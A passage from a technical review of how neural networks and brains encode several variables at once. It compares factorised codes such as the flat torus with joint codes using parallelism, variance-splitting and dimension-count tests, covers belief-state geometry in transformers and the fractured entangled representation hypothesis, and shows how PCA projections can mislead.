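A plot of the first three components was misleading. The activity looked like a doughnut, with one orientation running around the hole and the other around the tube, but later in the trial the two had swapped places. To make this swap in three dimensions, the surface would have had to pass through itself. When the input is constant, the network's current state determines everything that follows, so different paths cannot cross. Cueva and colleagues therefore took the swap as a sign that the surface occupied more than three dimensions.

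They then applied PCA to each slice and compared the first two components across slices:

- In the orthogonality test, they measured the angles between components from slices where the first orientation varied and components from slices where the second varied. These angles clustered around 90°.
- In the parallelism test, they tried to reconstruct the components of one slice from those of another. The error is 0 if the two planes are parallel and 1 if they are orthogonal. It was near 0 for slices where the same orientation varied, and near 1 for slices where different orientations varied.

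Both results match the flat torus. The networks developed this pattern gradually during training. Cueva and colleagues got similar results with other activation functions, noise levels and output formats, and with a different training algorithm. They conclude that the orthogonality and parallelism tests can distinguish the flat torus from the doughnut, while topological analysis cannot.

In another experiment, to reproduce the errors people make on this task, they added noise during training and required the network to report whether the second line was clockwise from the first. The slices for the two orientations were then further from orthogonal, and slices where the same orientation varied were no longer parallel, but the surface still resembled a flat torus more than a doughnut.

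Cueva and colleagues attribute the distortion to the extra output and the correlated errors that came with it. They also argue that a linear readout can separate clockwise from anticlockwise pairs on an undistorted flat torus. This cannot be true over the full range of orientations:

1. A linear readout of a code f(a) + g(b) is itself a sum, F(a) + G(b).
2. Consider the four pairs (90°, 0°), (180°, 90°), (270°, 180°) and (0°, 270°), in which *a* is 90° ahead of *b*. The readout has to be above its threshold for all of them.
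3. Now consider (0°, 90°), (90°, 180°), (180°, 270°) and (270°, 0°), in which *a* is 90° behind *b*. The readout has to be below the threshold for all of them.
4. Both sets contain the same four values of *a* and the same four values of *b*, so the readout has the same total over each set. It cannot be above the threshold throughout one set and below it throughout the other.

A network that reports the order correctly over the full range through a linear output must therefore have joint terms, which would produce slices that are not parallel.

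### Planes and distances in the five codes

Cueva and colleagues tested the networks against two ideal shapes. We can work out the results of the same tests for all five codes from their formulas alone. An *a*-circle is the circle that a code traces when only *a* varies, and a *b*-circle is the circle it traces when only *b* varies.

| Code | Are *a*-circles parallel to each other? | Are *b*-circles parallel to each other? | Smallest angle between an *a*-circle's plane and a *b*-circle's plane |
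|---|---|---|---|
| Flat torus | yes | yes | 90° |
| Doughnut torus | yes, but diameters run from 2 to 6 | no | 0° |
| Tensor code | no | no | 60° |
| Vector-sum disc | yes | yes | 0° |
| Angle-sum circle | yes | yes | 0° |

The *a*-circles of the doughnut are all horizontal, so they pass the parallelism test even though their diameters differ by a factor of three. The *b*-circles are vertical, and their planes rotate as *a* changes, so they fail it. The doughnut also fails the orthogonality test, because any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share at least a line.

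In the tensor code, the part of the activation that changes along a *b*-circle is

(cos b, sin b, cos a cos b, cos a sin b, sin a cos b, sin a sin b).

Half a turn of *a* reverses the sign of the last four coordinates and leaves the first two unchanged. The two contributions to the cosine between the planes then cancel, so *b*-circles separated by half a turn of *a* lie in orthogonal planes. For a quarter turn, the planes meet at 60°. The tensor code would therefore clearly fail a parallelism test, even though its slices are all circles of the same size.

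If a code passes both tests exactly for both variables, it must be factorised. Suppose that changing *a* moves the activation only within one subspace, and changing *b* moves it only within another, orthogonal subspace. Then changing *b* cannot affect the component of the activation in the subspace of *a*, and vice versa. Each component depends on only one variable, so the activation is a sum f(a) + g(b).

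This argument needs orthogonality as well as parallelism. All the slices of the angle-sum circle lie in the same plane, so they are parallel, yet the code consists entirely of joint terms. The tests also miss any joint terms outside the components that the experimenter keeps, and Cueva and colleagues kept two per slice.

Distances can be used to test for a factorised code without finding any planes. In a factorised code, the squared distance for changing both variables equals the sum of the squared distances for changing each one alone, by Pythagoras' theorem. The squared distances for half-turn changes are as follows.

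| Code | Only *a* changes | Only *b* changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat torus | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Doughnut torus | 4 to 36 | 4 | 16 to 20 |
| Tensor code | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Vector-sum disc | 4 | 4 | 0 to 16 |
| Angle-sum circle | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The flat torus passes, since 4 + 4 = 8. The tensor code fails. Its first two squared distances add up to 16, but the squared distance when both angles change is only 8, because the products do not change. For example, cos a cos b keeps its value when both cosines change sign.

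On the disc, the result depends on the starting point. It is 16 when the angles are equal, 0 when they are opposite and 8 when they are 90° apart. The average over all starting points is also 8, so an experimenter who averages before comparing would mistake the disc for the flat torus.

Noise can make a factorised code fail this test. It adds roughly the same amount to every measured squared distance, so the sum of two squared distances includes that amount twice, but the combined squared distance includes it only once. An experimenter can estimate the amount from repeated measurements at the same pair of values and subtract it from each squared distance.

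### Splitting the variance

The interaction share measures joint terms directly. Calculating it requires a balanced grid, in which every value of *a* occurs equally often with every value of *b*. The rest of the variance then splits into a part due to *a* alone and a part due to *b* alone. The shares for the five codes again follow from their formulas.

| Code | *a* alone | *b* alone | Interaction |
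|---|---|---|---|
| Flat torus | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Doughnut torus | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Tensor code | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Vector-sum disc | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Angle-sum circle | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On the doughnut, most of the variance comes from the terms 2 cos *a* and 2 sin *a*. Three evenly spaced values of each angle are enough to get these exact shares. If some combinations of *a* and *b* are missing, the average over *b* at each *a* can include part of *g*, which makes the split unreliable.

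An interaction share of zero does not show that a code is factorised, because the disc has the same shares as the flat torus. An orthogonality test is also needed, since the planes of f and g are orthogonal on the flat torus but coincide on the disc. Orthogonality alone is not enough either, because the planes are also orthogonal in the tensor code, where a third of the variance is in the interaction.

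Most of the noise in the grid averages goes into the interaction. On an 8 × 8 grid, the 64 averages allow 63 independent comparisons, of which 7 belong to each variable and 49 to the interaction. The flat torus has a total variance of 2, so if noise adds a total variance of 0.5 to each average, its expected interaction share is about 15%, which is more than the doughnut's true interaction share. One remedy is to estimate the interaction separately from two halves of the trials and average the product of the two estimates, so that independent noise cancels on average.

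### Parallelism and generalisation with few conditions

Many experiments use only two values of each variable, so their slices are pairs of points. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defined two scores for such data.

The parallelism score for a variable is the average cosine between its coding directions, each measured in a different pair of conditions. A coding direction runs from the average activation in one condition to the average activation in a condition where the variable has its other value. Bernardi and colleagues try every way of pairing the conditions and report the highest score.

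Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the accuracy of a linear classifier in conditions left out of its training data. For example, an experimenter trains a classifier to decode *a* when *b* is 0° and tests it when *b* is 180°. Ordinary decoding accuracy is a less demanding test, because the classifier trains on some trials from every condition.

*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) uses the same cosine to compare directions in two contexts, such as the direction from circles to squares among red objects and the corresponding direction among blue objects. Under mild assumptions, changes in a linear probe's generalisation error are highly predictable from this cosine.

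The five codes show how the two scores can differ. The values in the next table come from the formulas, assuming that *a* and *b* are each either 0° or 180°, that there is no noise, and that the classifier places its boundary halfway between the two training points.

| Code | Cosine for *a* | CCGP for *a* | Cosine for *b* | CCGP for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat torus | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
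| Doughnut torus | 1 | 100% | −1 | 50% |
| Tensor code | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Vector-sum disc | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Angle-sum circle | −1 | 0% | −1 | 0% |

On the disc, the coding directions are parallel, but the classifier does no better than chance. When *b* is 0°, the two values of *a* give first coordinates of 2 and 0, so the boundary is at 1. When *b* is 180°, they give 0 and −2, which both fall on the same side of it. Bernardi and colleagues note more generally that generalisation can fail when four conditions form a parallelogram rather than a rectangle.

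The amount of overlap a code can have depends on the angle between its planes. For the flat torus with tilted planes, the classifier in this example works at any angle above 60°. Below 60°, its accuracy falls to 50%, although a classifier trained on all four conditions would be perfect at any angle above 0°.

Vafidis and colleagues found a related pattern in trained networks. The closer the decoders for different variables were to being at right angles to each other, the better they generalised to a quadrant of values left out of training. Decoders in small transformers were nearly at right angles as soon as there were as many tasks as variables, while recurrent networks needed many more tasks. The recurrent networks' decoders also generalised well when the two variables were correlated at up to 0.97 in training, and failed only when the correlation was perfect.

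The choice of conditions can change the result. If *a* is still 0° or 180° but *b* is 90° or 270°, the four points form a square on the disc and a rectangle on the doughnut. Both codes then get perfect scores for both variables, and their interaction share on these four points is zero. The tensor code still fails, but it would look better if the two values of *b* were only 30° apart, where the cosine for *a* is 0.93. A test with only two values per variable should therefore use several pairs of values.

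### Generalisation in brain recordings

Bernardi and colleagues applied their scores to recordings from 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. The neurons were in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Two of the images led to a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses switched without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of which set of rules, or context, applied.

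Context, reward and action each take two values, which gives eight conditions. There are 35 ways to divide these into two groups of four. Bernardi and colleagues calculated the scores for all 35 so that they would not favour the three variables they expected to find.

Just before the neurons responded to a new image, a linear classifier could decode most of the 35 divisions from each area, but CCGP was above chance for far fewer. Context and the previous trial's reward generalised in all three areas. The previous action generalised in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, even though it was decodable there. After the image appeared, decoding accuracy for context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was about 90%, while CCGP was at chance. Being able to decode a variable is therefore weak evidence that its code stays the same across conditions.

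The recordings also show that good generalisation does not require a factorised code. Three binary variables in a perfectly factorised code place the eight conditions at the corners of a box. Bernardi and colleagues simulated such boxes and adjusted the side lengths until CCGP for the three variables matched the recordings. They then compared the average decoding accuracy over all 35 divisions, which they call the shattering dimensionality. In the recordings, it was 0.70 to 0.75 in the three areas before the response to the image, higher than in any of the simulated boxes. A linear classifier cannot make some divisions of a box's corners, such as separating the conditions where two variables have the same value from those where they differ, but joint terms make these divisions possible.

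CCGP for context was also lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. It fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex, and all three decreases were statistically significant. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas, with standard deviations of about 0.1, and these decreases were not significant. In the two cortical areas, they were about as large as the decreases in CCGP but less certain, so the data do not show that mistakes affect the geometry of the code and leave its information intact.

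Artificial networks showed a similar combination of generalisation and joint terms. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as small or large. Of the 35 ways to divide the eight digits into two groups of four, only these two had a CCGP significantly above chance in the last hidden layer. A linear classifier could still decode all 35, with an average accuracy of 0.96.

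CCGP can be high despite joint terms partly because the classifier may train on several conditions at once. Bernardi and colleagues split eight conditions into two groups of four, then trained on three from each group and tested on the fourth. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses the same split. Suppose the tensor code has *a* at 0° or 180° and *b* at four values 90° apart. Any three values of *b* include two that are opposite, and the product terms cancel between them. Bernardi and colleagues used a classifier that maximises the distance between its boundary and the nearest training points. In this example, such a classifier relies only on cos *a*, so it reads *a* perfectly in the held-out conditions even though the interaction share is still 33%.

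## Counting the dimensions of factorised and joint codes

Two codes with the same topology and intrinsic dimension can still differ in embedding dimension. The flat torus and the tensor code both have an intrinsic dimension of 2, but the flat torus occupies four linear directions and the tensor code eight. The gap grows so fast with more variables that a rough count of these directions can be enough to tell a factorised code from a full joint one.

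### Sums and products

Suppose a network tracks N variables, or factors, and a vector of d_n numbers describes the state of factor n. One of these numbers, or one combination of them, is constant, so the vector varies in only d_n − 1 directions. For an angle *a*, the vector is (1, cos a, sin a), which has d = 3 and varies in two directions.

A factorised code places the varying parts side by side in orthogonal subspaces. The number of dimensions it needs is

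D_fact = (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1).

A full joint code holds every product of one number from each vector, and again one combination is constant:

D_joint = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1.

For two angles, multiplying each entry of (1, cos a, sin a) by each entry of (1, cos b, sin b) gives nine products. One is the constant 1, and the other eight are the coordinates of the tensor code. The tensor code therefore has 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 dimensions, while the factorised code has 2 + 2 = 4.

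Many codes match neither formula. The ideal grid-cell code has six dimensions. The doughnut torus has only three, fewer than the flat torus, although it is a joint code. A low count is therefore no proof of a factorised code, and a high count is no proof of a joint one. For example, the code

(cos a, sin a, cos 2a, sin 2a, cos b, sin b, cos 2b, sin 2b)

is factorised and has eight dimensions, as many as the tensor code. To interpret a count, an experimenter needs to know in advance which vector describes each factor.

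### Beliefs about hidden processes

Shai and colleagues knew these vectors because they designed the processes that generated their training data. Each process has a hidden state that changes at every step and affects the next token. A network receives only the tokens, so it has to infer the state from them.

The predictive vector holds everything that the tokens so far reveal about future tokens. For a process with d hidden states, it is usually a list of d probabilities, one per state. They add up to 1, so the vector varies in d − 1 directions. Each new token x updates the vector η to

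η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The entry of the matrix T^(x) in row s and column s′ is the probability that a process in state s emits x and moves to s′. Dividing makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

When several processes run in parallel, the complete predictive vector needs a probability for every combination of their states. The processes are conditionally independent if, for every token,

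T^(x) = T₁^(x) ⊗ T₂^(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N^(x),

where the tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the others. In that case a factorised code loses nothing:

1. Suppose that the beliefs about the processes start out independent, so the joint vector is η₁ ⊗ η₂ ⊗ … ⊗ η_N.
2. A token then updates each process's beliefs separately, because (η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = (η₁T₁) ⊗ (η₂T₂). The joint vector remains a product.
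3. Adding up the joint probabilities over the states of all the other processes gives η_n for any one process.
4. Multiplying the separate vectors gives back the joint vector.

Take two processes with two states each. Let p be the probability that the first is in state 1, and q the probability that the second is in state 1. The joint code is (pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q)), a curved surface that occupies three linear dimensions. The factorised code is (p, q), a flat square.

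As with the flat torus and the tensor code, linear probes could not have shown which code a network uses. They recover p and q perfectly from both the square and the curved surface. On the curved surface, p is the sum of the first two coordinates and q is the sum of the first and third.

Topology would not have distinguished the two codes either, because the square and the surface differ only in the number of dimensions they span. They are homeomorphic, and so are the subsets of them that the network's beliefs occupy.

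### Five processes and 433 tokens

Shai and colleagues combined five processes. Three were Mess3 processes, which have three hidden states and emit one of three symbols. The other two were Bloch Walks, which emit one of four symbols. A vector of three numbers can describe a Bloch Walk exactly, but no finite set of hidden states can. At each step, the five symbols became a single token. There are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433. The tokens were arbitrary numbers, so nothing about an individual token showed that it stood for five symbols.

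All five processes have d = 3, which gives 10 dimensions for the factorised code and 242 for the joint code. Many of the 242 directions carry little variance, so Shai and colleagues also calculated how many principal components account for 95% of each code's variance. They got 10 for the factorised code and 135 for the joint code.

Four-layer transformers were trained to predict the next token. Before training, the activations after the last layer needed about 100 components to explain 95% of their variance. This number fell below 10 early in training, then settled at 11.

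In these networks the residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint code even at the 95% threshold. This lack of space does not seem to explain the low count, because transformers with 480 dimensions, enough for all 242 dimensions of the joint code, also learned a code close to the factorised prediction. Sequences of 33 or 101 tokens gave similar results to the original eight-token sequences.

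In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each one's behaviour depended on those before it. This made their states correlated, but they were still conditionally independent. The number of components fell to 10, again as expected for a factorised code.

The networks already separated the processes in the token embedding, the table that assigns each token its initial vector. After training, this table used about 12 directions. This matches the sum for the current symbols, because three processes with three symbols each and two with four need 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 directions. Different pairs of principal components grouped the tokens by the symbols of different processes. An untrained table had no such structure, so the networks had learned the five symbols from the statistics of the sequences alone.

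### Varying one process at a time

A total of 11 does not show whether each process has its own directions. To find out, Shai and colleagues used what they call a vary-one analysis:

1. Fix the symbol sequences of four processes and generate many different sequences for the fifth.
2. Record the activations and subtract their mean, which removes the contribution of the four fixed processes.
3. Repeat this with many other fixed sequences, pool the results and apply PCA.
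4. Count the components needed to reach 95% of the variance.
5. Do the same for the other processes, then pool all the data and count the components of this union.

If the processes share no directions, the five separate counts add up to the count for the union. Before training, their sum was far larger than the union's count. After training, the sum was 14 and the union's count was 12. Each Bloch Walk took four components instead of the predicted two, which accounts for the difference between 14 and the ideal total of 10.

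The five codes for two angles show what the comparison can detect. The table counts every direction, however little variance it carries.

| Code | Varying *a* | Varying *b* | Sum | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat torus | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Doughnut torus | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Tensor code | 6 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Vector-sum disc | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Angle-sum circle | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Only the flat torus has equal totals. In the tensor code, the four products change with either angle, so both separate counts include them and the sum is four too large. The factorised code with cos 2a and cos 2b passes, since 4 + 4 = 8. Comparing the sum with the union therefore works even when the experimenter does not know how many directions each factor should take.

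The totals can be equal even when the subspaces are not orthogonal, though an appendix by Shai and colleagues treats the two properties as equivalent. Two planes can meet at a small angle without sharing a direction. For example, the flat torus with tilted planes has 2 + 2 = 4 dimensions at any angle above 0°. With a 95% threshold, the totals still match at any angle above about 37°.

Shai and colleagues also measured orthogonality directly. Their overlap score is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, so it is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and 1 when one contains the other. For the tilted torus it is cos² φ, which is 0.25 at 60°. During training, the score dropped markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only when it was calculated from the first two principal components of each process. Later components carried relatively little variance.

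Low overlap in the first two components would not rule out joint terms, since the tensor code would also score zero on this test. The evidence against a joint code in the transformers therefore comes from the dimension counts, while the overlap score shows that the main directions are nearly at right angles.

The vary-one analysis works only for independent processes. In a chain, later processes respond to earlier ones, so the experimenter cannot vary one process freely while holding the later ones fixed. For such data, Shai and colleagues get each process's subspace from the coefficients of the linear regression that recovers its predictive vector.

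### When a factorised code loses information

To test whether transformers prefer factorised codes, Shai and colleagues made such a code inexact by giving each token a probability ε of being replaced with a random one. A genuine token carries information about all five processes, while a random token carries none. Because the network cannot distinguish the two, its beliefs about the processes should become correlated.

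Suppose a token is equally likely to be genuine or random. A genuine token would mean that two processes are both in state 1, while a random one would leave all four combinations of their states equally likely. The probability that both are in state 1 is then ½ × 1 + ½ × ¼ = 0.625. Each process alone is in state 1 with probability 0.75, so if the two were independent, the joint probability would be 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. A factorised code keeps only the two separate probabilities, so it loses the correlation.

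The experiments covered values of ε from 0 to 0.5. In every case, the activations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps and expanded only later, if at all. With ε up to 0.05, the final codes differed little from those without noise. From 0.1 upwards, they took up more dimensions as ε increased, but even at 0.5 the spread of variance was closer to the factorised prediction than to the joint one.

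Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factorised codes, meaning that training favours these codes even when others predict better. The order of learning is only weak evidence for this, because separate beliefs may provide most of the possible improvement in prediction, and gradient descent would then probably learn them first even without the bias. The noise-free transformers with 480 dimensions are better evidence, because factorised and joint codes both allow perfect prediction in that case and the networks had enough dimensions for either.

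Recurrent networks gave less clear results. In a simple recurrent network with 32 units, 10 components held about 95% of the variance. With 64 units, it took about 16 components, and an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control its memory) showed a similar spread with 32 units. All of these networks had too few units for the joint code. A simple recurrent network with 256 units had enough, but its activations were still closer to the factorised prediction. So transformers are not the only networks that tend to factorise, but their codes were more compact.

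### Agents that influence each other

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the approach to processes that influence each other in loops. Two members of the team had also worked with Shai, so the study is not a fully independent replication. The team trained transformers on the outputs of simulated agents in a ring, where each agent's output was the next agent's input. Each agent had three hidden states and three possible outputs. Predicting an agent requires beliefs about both its state and its latest output, so d = 3 × 3 = 9. For N agents, the factorised code has 8N dimensions and the joint code has 9^N − 1.

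| Agents | Factorised code, all dimensions | Joint code, all dimensions | Joint code, at 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 728 | 19 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 | 52 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 | 124 |

With three or more agents, the transformers' component count at the 95% threshold was within one of the factorised code's. The joint code would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many components.

The table also shows why both predictions must use the same threshold as the measurement. With three agents, the joint code reaches 95% of its variance in 19 dimensions, fewer than the 24 that the formula gives for the factorised code. Someone who compared a measured count of 19 with the formulas would mistake a joint code for a factorised one.

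In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues removed one of two agents' outputs from the training sequences, which breaks conditional independence. With all outputs visible, the best possible predictions require only an eight-dimensional factorised code, but with one agent's outputs hidden they require about 22 dimensions. The transformers' count at 95% rose in all ten comparisons, from an average of 16 to 27. Because the counts increased when the best possible predictions required a joint code, the networks were not just compressing their activations as far as possible. But the counts ranged from 10 to 21 with all outputs visible and from 12 to 42 with one agent's hidden, so a single count of about 20 would not have identified the code.

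Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the networks use these subspaces. They replaced the activations that encode beliefs about one agent with those from a different token sequence. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the best prediction for the edited beliefs. This is stronger evidence of use than a successful probe, although such edits had no effect for some other processes.

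### Known factors and variance thresholds

These transformers were all small and trained on synthetic sequences. The researchers also knew every process and its predictive vector, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

Two studies from 2026 partly relax these conditions. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write text while a hidden variable with eight values pushed the model's activations in one of eight directions. The variable moved between neighbouring values on a ring. A transformer with 110 million parameters, trained from scratch on this text, encoded beliefs about the variable, and a linear readout explained 49% of the variance of the ideal beliefs. The readout explained 41% for a second transformer, trained on text in which the variable jumped between values at random, so most of the score does not depend on having learned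 the ring. The experiment planted only one variable, so it does not test whether a network represents several variables separately.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) presents a method meant to work without knowing the processes in advance. It groups the features that a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many rarely active features) finds in a transformer. Tested on five synthetic processes with 432 tokens, it recovered all of them without supervision, with a mean R² of 0.61. Levinson describes his results for the pretrained language model Gemma-2-9B as preliminary.

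The count depends on a variance threshold even when the factors are known. If the products in the tensor code shrink to 30% of their usual size, they hold 4.3% of the variance. The other four directions then hold more than 95%, so a 95% threshold gives a count of 4, the same as for the flat torus. A plateau at 11 dimensions is therefore compatible with a weak joint term, and discarding small components can hide that term from later tests. Shai and colleagues found that their overall conclusions from the vary-one counts held for thresholds from 90% to 99%. Ehrlich and colleagues add that such counts cannot detect features stored in superposition.

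The factors may not be unique. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that two agents in a loop can generate any sequence of pairs of symbols, so a description in terms of separate parts always exists, but it saves dimensions only if the parts are small. A process may have several such descriptions, and which one a transformer would learn is an open question.

### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

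Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, are much less confident that ordinary training keeps independent things separate. They hypothesise that it tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation", even when the network's outputs are perfect. A representation is fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected, redundant pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent influence each other. They contrast this with an ideal "unified factored representation", which has one mechanism for each regularity and no interference between them.

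Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour. Running the network on every pixel therefore also produces an image of each hidden neuron's activity. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers converted this network to a layered form and used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull.

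The two networks' outputs look identical, but their hidden neurons differ. The skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the evolved network and persists, but appears only at the output of the trained one. Changing selected single weights of the evolved network made the mouth open or one eye wink, while changing a weight of the trained network distorted the image in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues also used PCA and changes along random directions in weight space to check whether a rotation of activation space might reveal orderly features in the trained network, and still found disorder.

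These terms overlap only partly with "joint" and "factorised" codes. Kumar and colleagues report that the 2020 language model GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials, but gave the wrong total in three trials with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Suppose a network stored the total in one direction for stationery and in an orthogonal direction for animals. If both kinds of object are equally common, half of the variance due to the total is in its interaction with the kind of object, so this is a joint code. This kind of fracture raises the dimension count, because the network uses two dimensions for the total when one would be enough. A single linear probe would not reveal the fracture, because it could still recover the total perfectly by adding the two coordinates.

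The dimension counts of Shai and colleagues are evidence against such redundant copies in their transformers, at least among the directions with substantial variance. They also show that gradient descent can produce nearly orthogonal subspaces even when nothing in training specifically encourages them. These results do not refute the hypothesis in general, because the hidden processes were a clear set of independent factors for the transformers to learn, whereas the mouth and eyes do not vary independently in a single image of a skull. Much of the evidence from the skull also concerns weights, and a network could compute a perfect flat torus through weights that no one can change separately.

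The skull is only evidence by analogy about large models. The GPT-3 example uses a model that is now several generations old, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become harder to find in larger models. They argue that the underlying fracture may remain, but a better representation would explain the better behaviour at least as easily.

Two papers from 2026 develop the hypothesis, but both are partly by the same researchers and neither is an independent replication. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared hand-built networks that compute |x| with ordinary trained ones. The hand-built networks have a single weight that controls the slope on both sides of zero, which the trained networks lack. They repeatedly trained both kinds towards a different slope and back, using only positive x, and then measured the error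 for negative x. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less, and so did Picbreeder networks in a similar test with images. The advantage held only for changes that suited the network's existing structure, and too large a change of slope could destroy the shared mechanism.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to induce unified factored representations during training. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the main network's activations, and rewarded the main network for activations that the autoencoder could compress. In image networks, the hidden neurons became visibly more regular. A transformer trained this way on division modulo 97 generalised in about a twelfth as many training steps as one trained with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) alone.

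Neither result shows that the activations became factorised as a sum f(a) + g(b). Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanistic understanding of the two kinds of representation is still undeveloped. Compressibility is also an imperfect guide to factorisation, because a flexible autoencoder can reduce both the flat torus and the tensor code to the same few numbers. Comparing vary-one counts before and after this training would show whether it removes joint terms or only makes them more regular.

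## How projections mislead

The tests described so far work in any number of dimensions, but people can only see two or three. Researchers often project activation vectors into fewer dimensions to plot them or to remove noise before another test. A projection can discard the joint terms that the test is meant to find, making a joint code look factorised. It can also make a factorised code look overlapping, or change the number of holes in the shape.

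### PCA on the five codes

If all pairs of angles are equally common and there is no noise, we can calculate what PCA does to the codes for two angles from the codes' formulas.

Each of the four coordinates of the flat torus carries 25% of the variance. PCA ranks directions by variance, so here the ranking is a tie, and small accidents of sampling decide which directions come first. Any two of them hold 50% of the variance, but the plots can look completely different:

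- (cos a, sin a) is a circle, with Betti numbers (1, 1, 0). The plot contains nothing about *b*.
- (cos a, cos b) is a filled square, with Betti numbers (1, 0, 0). Most points in it stand for four different pairs of angles, because changing the sign of *a* or *b* makes no difference.
- (cos a + cos b, sin a + sin b), divided by √2, is the vector-sum disc on a smaller scale.

A two-component plot cannot distinguish the flat torus from the disc, but the discarded variance does, because it is 50% for the torus and zero for the disc. In the modular addition networks, two components held over 99% of the variance, so the projection did not create the disc seen there.

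Three components hold 75% of the variance of the flat torus. If PCA leaves out sin b, the result is (cos a, sin a, cos b), a cylinder with Betti numbers (1, 1, 0), on which *b* and −*b* coincide. Leaving out a mixture of the two angles does not help. Without the direction (cos a + cos b)/√2, for example, the remaining view is

(sin a, sin b, (cos b − cos a)/√2).

This surface consists of two hollow shells that touch along two crossing lines. Its Betti numbers are (1, 0, 2), so the projection loses both of the torus's loops and adds a void. Unequal mixtures give (1, 1, 2). No linear projection into three dimensions gives the correct (1, 2, 1), because every such projection maps some distinct pairs of angles to the same point. This is why the torus in the recurrent networks of Cueva and colleagues seemed to pass through itself in a plot of three components.

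The mixed view also gives a misleading result on the orthogonality test. Its *a*-slices lie in the plane of the first and third axes, and its *b*-slices lie in the plane of the second and third. The two planes share a line, so the smallest angle between them is 0°, the same as for the doughnut torus. However, the interaction share stays at zero, because a linear projection of f(a) + g(b) is the projection of f(a) plus the projection of g(b), with no joint term.

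Projection can easily remove an interaction. In the tensor code, the four coordinates that depend on one angle carry 16.7% of the variance each, and the four products carry 8.3% each. Keeping only the first four principal components therefore leaves exactly the flat torus and discards all the joint terms. The next table gives the variance that remains after truncation and the share of it that comes from interactions.

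| Components kept | Flat torus | Doughnut torus | Tensor code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% kept, 0% interaction | 90% kept, 11% interaction | 33% kept, 0% interaction |
| 3 | 75% kept, 0% interaction | 100% kept, 10% interaction | 50% kept, 0% interaction |
| 4 | 100% kept, 0% interaction | | 67% kept, 0% interaction |
| 6 | | | 83% kept, 20% interaction |
| 8 | | | 100% kept, 33% interaction |

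The 80% variance threshold common in neuroscience would keep six components of the tensor code and understate its interaction share. It would keep only two components of the doughnut, projecting it onto a flat band between circles of radius 1 and 3. This band has Betti numbers (1, 1, 0), so the projection loses one of the doughnut's loops and its void, along with a tenth of the variance.

Truncation can also exaggerate the interaction. If the products in the tensor code are 1.5 times as large, each has more variance than any non-product coordinate, and the interaction share of the full code is 53%. The first four components are then the four products, so keeping only these components raises the interaction share to 100%. It also gives (a, b) and (a + 180°, b + 180°) the same activation vector, although the full code gives them different vectors.

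### Arcs and phantom oscillations

PCA can also make data look cyclic when nothing in them repeats, because the components of smooth data tend to be waves. If the correlation between two activations depends only on how far apart their values of a variable are, and that variable is an angle, the scores on the components (the positions of the activations along them) are exactly sines and cosines of the angle or its multiples. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar result for physical systems whose statistics are the same everywhere on a grid. The components correspond to the waves that fit the grid, and their variances correspond to the Fourier transform of the samples.

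A variable that lies on an interval also produces waves in the principal components. One example is a random walk, in which the activation vector moves a small step in a random direction at each moment from t = 0 to t = 1. With many units and many steps, the score on the k-th principal component is proportional to cos(kπt), and that component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first three components account for 61%, 15% and 7%. The second traces one full cycle and the fourth traces two, even though the walk is not periodic and does not return to its start.

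The plots look structured as well:

- The first component against the second gives an arc. Because cos 2πt = 2 cos² πt − 1, the points lie on a parabola.
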